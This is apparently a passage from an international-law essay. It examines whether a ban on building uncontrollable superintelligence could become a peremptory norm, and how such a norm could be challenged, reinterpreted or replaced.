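Making a norm peremptory doesn't provide inspectors or a court. As Spain's delegate pointed out in 2022, a state can't bring a case to the International Court of Justice merely by alleging that another state has broken a peremptory norm.

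### Whether an objector is bound

Under the Commission's conclusions, a state that has persistently objected to a customary norm loses its exemption once the norm becomes peremptory. A state that had opposed an AI ban for 20 years, and was lawfully exempt while it was ordinary customary law, would then be bound. Tladi, who led the Commission's work on the subject, calls even the less contested effects of peremptory norms "nothing short of revolutionary" in *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms*. The first effect he lists is that such norms create obligations without a state's consent.

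Russia disputed this exclusion in 2022. Its delegate said that an obligation cannot arise against a state's will, and doubted that the exclusion was consistent with a test based on acceptance by states "as a whole". Cyprus defended the exclusion, arguing that peremptory norms rank above other rules.

Britain argued that persistent objections to a customary rule as it forms, especially from states it particularly affects, help show whether the rule is peremptory. On this view, the United States wouldn't need an exemption from a peremptory AI ban, because its opposition would be evidence that the ban wasn't peremptory. Argentina accepted that a very large majority of states was enough to establish a peremptory norm, but wanted each state's position on what the norm covers to have legal effects.

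Russia's objection is hard to reconcile with the purpose of peremptory norms, since a state that wanted to practise slavery could refuse its consent. The British argument is more reasonable and would matter more for AI, because only a few governments can build frontier models, whereas any government can commit torture. The objections of those few would therefore carry unusual weight.

### Testing a ban on uncontrolled superintelligence

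A ban could read: "No state may build, or allow anyone to build, an AI system that is far more capable than people and that nobody can reliably control." It would fail the first step today because no customary rule limits frontier development, and no treaty or widespread national law contains such a ban.

It would fail the second step too, because governments have hardly discussed AI limits in legal terms, let alone called one non-derogable. They might still agree on the principle of the ban fairly easily, because few would openly claim a right to build a machine that they couldn't control, just as governments that torture people usually deny it. But that agreement would constrain developers little, since each could say that its own system was under control.

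Suppose that in 2035, 165 of the UN's 193 members declare that the ban is already law and allows no derogation, while the United States and China refuse to join them. That majority might be large and representative enough for the second step, acceptance of the ban as peremptory. Kleinlein, in *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)*, notes that the Commission requires specially affected states to participate when custom forms, but not when a norm becomes peremptory. He thinks the difference is unimportant for the existing peremptory norms. It would be important for AI, because the United States and China could still block the first step by keeping the ban from becoming custom.

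The Commission accepts that treaty provisions and general principles of law, as well as custom, can be the basis of a peremptory norm. Governments are doubtful about both alternatives to custom. South Africa would count a treaty provision only if it reflected custom, and the Netherlands thinks that treaties and general principles can play only a limited part. General principles may still be the more promising of the two. If nearly every country made it a crime to build an uncontrolled superintelligence, lawyers could argue that the ban was a principle common to national legal systems. Countries without large data centres would lose little by passing such laws. But a court would probably hesitate to accept the argument if American and Chinese law still permitted building one.

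### The argument from survival

The best legal argument for a peremptory AI ban comes from an advisory opinion on the climate emergency. Chile and Colombia had asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what human rights law requires of states in that emergency. In *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), the court concluded that the prohibition of massive and irreversible damage to the environment is peremptory. No international court had explicitly said this before, according to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025).

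The reasoning goes from a threat to human existence to the rank of the rule. In the full opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights first identifies the conduct it has in mind, including the irreversible destruction of primary forests, large-scale radioactive contamination and extreme climate change. It finds that such conduct can have consequences "of existential proportions". The argument then runs roughly as follows:

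1. International law already protects people through peremptory norms and through rights such as the right to life.
2. Nobody can enjoy that protection on a planet that no longer supports life.
3. If the law did not absolutely prohibit destroying those conditions, it would undermine the norms that it already treats as absolute.
4. Under the principle of effectiveness, judges should interpret obligations so that they achieve their purpose. If states can't meet a recognised obligation without a prior one, the law must recognise the prior one as well.

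The opinion supports the conclusion by arguing that human rights depend on the environment, that there is no other way to secure them, that the prohibition has a basis in legal principles and a growing consensus, and that it doesn't contradict existing law.

An advocate of an AI ban could use most of this argument. A superintelligence that killed everyone, or took away people's power to govern themselves, would end every human right at once. A ban limited to systems nobody can control would also meet the necessity requirement better than a general ban on frontier AI, because licensing and testing might make many powerful systems safe enough but would have failed for any system that remained uncontrollable. No treaty gives states a right to build such a system.

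The consensus is where the comparison breaks down, because scientists and governments agree much less about extinction from AI than about climate change.

### Why three judges disagreed

The vote on this point was four to three. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* lists the dissenters as Patricia Pérez Goldberg, Humberto Sierra Porto and the Court's president, Nancy Hernández López. In her separate opinion, *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López* (2025), Hernández López shared the majority's concern about irreversible damage but thought the rule did not meet the requirements of Article 53.

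She found no clear and uniform agreement among states that the duty allows no derogation. Even the most widely accepted environmental treaties, such as the Paris Agreement, leave governments a lot of discretion. Environmental law also mostly requires due diligence and lets states weigh harm against other aims. A government can lawfully decide to build a dam after studying the likely damage, but no such assessment can make torture lawful.

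Hernández López also accused the majority of confusing peremptory norms with duties owed to the international community as a whole. Every peremptory norm creates such duties, but many of these duties are not peremptory. She would have treated the duty to avoid irreversible environmental damage as one owed to the international community, but not as peremptory. She added that the Court's own 2023 judgment on pollution in the Peruvian town of La Oroya had only called for states to recognise a peremptory prohibition on such damage progressively.

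Her reading of the law is more convincing than the majority's. Under Article 53, the test is what states have accepted. Humanity's need for a rule gives states a reason to accept it but doesn't show that they have. The majority itself described state practice and treaties as an "emerging" recognition. Its reasoning also seems too broad, because it would apply to nuclear weapons as well. A large nuclear war could destroy the conditions for every human right, yet in 1996 the International Court of Justice found no customary ban on nuclear weapons as such. Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" in terms of legal sources, and DPLF's *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* also finds gaps in the reasoning.

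Her objection about due diligence would have less force against an AI ban, because a flat prohibition on uncontrolled superintelligence leaves nothing to weigh. The opinion could still influence states. Portugal had already said in 2022 that the Commission's list should have included environmental protection. If many governments endorsed the Inter-American Court's conclusion, advocates of an AI ban would have a precedent for arguments based on survival. But the opinion comes from a regional court, and the Commission treats judgments only as an aid to determining what states accept.

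### Whether an existing norm already covers AI

Deriving an AI ban from one of the eight listed norms might be easier than establishing a new norm, but most of the eight cover how people use an AI system and hardly cover building one. The prohibition of aggression would apply if a government used a superintelligence to attack its neighbour, but a training run is not an attack. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, which a reckless developer wouldn't have. The basic rules of humanitarian law mainly apply in armed conflict.

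The right of self-determination looks more promising. It protects a people's freedom to choose its own political future, and nobody would have that freedom if an AI system took control of the world. A lawyer could argue that a state violates this right if it knowingly allows a company to build such a system. But states developed the right in response to colonial rule and foreign occupation, where one state dominates another people, and an accident in a laboratory would be a very different case.

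Deriving the ban this way would avoid the need for nearly all states to accept a new norm, since the ban would only be an interpretation of one they already accept. For the same reason, governments could reject it by saying that they read the existing norm more narrowly. If Argentina is right that a state's view of a norm's scope has legal effects, a few such statements from the leading AI states could seriously weaken the argument.

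### Three ways a peremptory norm can change

States can modify a peremptory norm, but the Commission's conclusions leave open how. Ireland's delegate was concerned about the very idea of modification. Kleinlein, a legal scholar at the University of Kiel, describes three ways it could happen.

Article 53 lets states replace a peremptory norm with a later one of the same rank. In theory, the new norm begins as ordinary law and later becomes peremptory. But an ordinary rule that contradicts a peremptory norm can't come into existence, so the new norm seems unable to start. The Commission answers that states must accept the new practice as law and "at the same time" as peremptory. Some scholars consider this hardly conceivable. The Commission at first expected change to come through a treaty that most states joined, but now thinks custom is more likely.

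**Extinction.** States could also stop accepting a norm as peremptory without replacing it. Article 53 sets out how states may "modify" a norm, but Kleinlein thinks this word probably doesn't cover a norm that ceases to exist. An AI ban that lost its peremptory status this way might survive as ordinary custom, which states could set aside by treaty.

**Reinterpretation.** A norm's meaning can change while its wording stays the same, and nothing in Article 53 prevents this. Kleinlein's example is torture. During the "War on Terror", the United States tried to redefine torture by raising the level of suffering required and adding a requirement of specific intent. Under that requirement, an interrogator who hurt a prisoner to save lives would not be committing torture. The United States could argue this without disputing that torture is always prohibited. According to Kleinlein, Britain and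 Israel have also tried to narrow the definition and to justify some cruel treatment that falls short of torture.

A ban on uncontrolled superintelligence would be easy to erode in the same way. A government could say that a system is "controlled" if it has an off switch, or that it isn't "superintelligent" if people are still better at one task. It could also use the argument about intent to say that the ban covers only developers who mean to lose control, which would leave nobody covered.

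### How much protection the rank provides

Kleinlein concludes that the formal threshold for changing a peremptory norm is "high, but not categorically different" from the threshold for ordinary general law. Both require very broad support, but not from every state. Peremptory status also depends on what states accept, and consistent practice is not a separate requirement. He points out that this gives more influence to states that can rarely act on a matter. Barbados, for example, could help keep an AI ban peremptory even though it will probably never train a frontier model.

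He seems right about how much support change requires, but his comparison understates how much harder it would be to start changing a peremptory norm. Two states can agree to depart from ordinary custom between themselves and wait for others to copy them. If the norm is peremptory, their treaty is void, and other states must refuse to recognise the results of a serious breach. A new American president therefore could not begin by making a separate deal with Beijing.

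Kleinlein also proposes a presumption against change, which would apply to both new rules and new interpretations. He bases it on the content of the norms, since a society seldom reverses its most basic rules and lawyers shouldn't lightly assume that it has. In one possible version, the further an interpretation departs from the established meaning, the more acceptance it would need. He admits it is unclear how any of this would work in practice.

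This presumption would protect an AI ban less well than it protects the ban on torture. Torture has had a treaty definition since 1984, so one can judge how far a new reading departs from it, while a new AI norm would have no settled meaning. Unlike the wrongness of torture, the case for banning superintelligence also depends on a technical belief, that nobody can control it. Good evidence that someone could control it would weaken the case for presuming that the ban continues.

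The presumption would be weaker still for a compute cap. Article 53 doesn't strictly require a peremptory norm to protect a fundamental value, so states could in theory make a numerical cap peremptory. But Kleinlein's presumption rests on such values, and a limit of 10²⁷ operations doesn't seem to express one.

### A total ban that outlives its reason

Suppose that by 2045 a total ban on superintelligence has become a peremptory norm. In 2055 researchers develop a control method that most experts trust. The United States, China and 60 other countries then conclude a treaty that lets one jointly inspected laboratory build a superintelligence for medical research.

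The treaty would be void from the start, however careful its safeguards were. According to the International Law Commission, states can't keep the good parts of a treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm when they concluded it, so the inspection rules would be void along with the permission to build. The parties would also have to undo, as far as possible, whatever they had done under the treaty. The Commission thinks approval by the UN Security Council wouldn't help, although Britain doubts there is enough practice to let a state disregard a binding Council decision on this ground.

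In practice, the laboratory might operate for some time. The Commission recommends that a state challenging a treaty notify the other states and normally wait at least three months before acting. If another state objects, they should try to settle the matter. If they fail within 12 months and the objecting state offers to go to the International Court of Justice, the challenger should not act until the dispute is resolved.

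The result depends on timing and on the exact content of the ban:

| Situation | What happens to the treaty |
|---|---|
| States conclude it while the total ban is peremptory | It is void as a whole |
| States concluded it before the total ban became peremptory | It terminates, though separable parts may survive |
| The peremptory ban already exempts supervised development | It is valid if its supervision meets the exemption |
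| States as a whole have already replaced the total ban or stopped accepting it as peremptory | It is valid, unless some other peremptory norm forbids it |

If a new peremptory norm conflicts with part of an older treaty, the rest of the treaty survives only if it can be applied separately, the conflicting part was not an essential basis of the parties' consent, and continuing with the rest would not be unjust. This could affect any AI treaty that lets an agency lift the treaty's limits. If a total ban became peremptory, the clause giving the agency that power would lapse, and the rest of the treaty might lapse too if some governments had joined only because of that clause.

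A treaty with many more parties might change the norm itself. Kleinlein cites the argument that if a large majority of states join a treaty that contradicts a peremptory norm, one must assume they meant to change the old law. If 170 countries had joined the laboratory treaty, that could be evidence that a narrower ban, on unsupervised development, had replaced the total one. But nobody can say how many parties that would take. States would be safer declaring, perhaps in the General Assembly, that they now accept only the narrower ban as peremptory before concluding the treaty.

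### Wording that leaves room for supervision

States could avoid most of this trouble by never treating the ban as total. The law on the use of force is a useful model. States may not attack one another, but they may defend themselves or act with the Security Council's authorisation, so nobody has to change the prohibition each time. An AI norm could similarly prohibit "building an AI system that could escape human control, except under effective international supervision". The 2055 treaty might then be lawful from the day states concluded it.

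The hard part is deciding who judges whether supervision is effective. If each government can decide for itself, the exception will nullify the ban, but if nearly all states must agree, the exception will be almost as hard to use as changing the norm. A reasonable compromise would be a standing body that could approve a project only with support from both the leading AI states and the others. A treaty would have to create that body and set its voting rules.

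This wording would have to come from what governments repeatedly say and sign, because nobody drafts a customary norm. Governments that want to keep supervised development possible should therefore include the same exception each time they endorse a ban, and avoid phrases such as "under any circumstances". Conditions for relaxing a compute cap belong in a treaty, which could also state that its parties don't regard the cap itself as peremptory.
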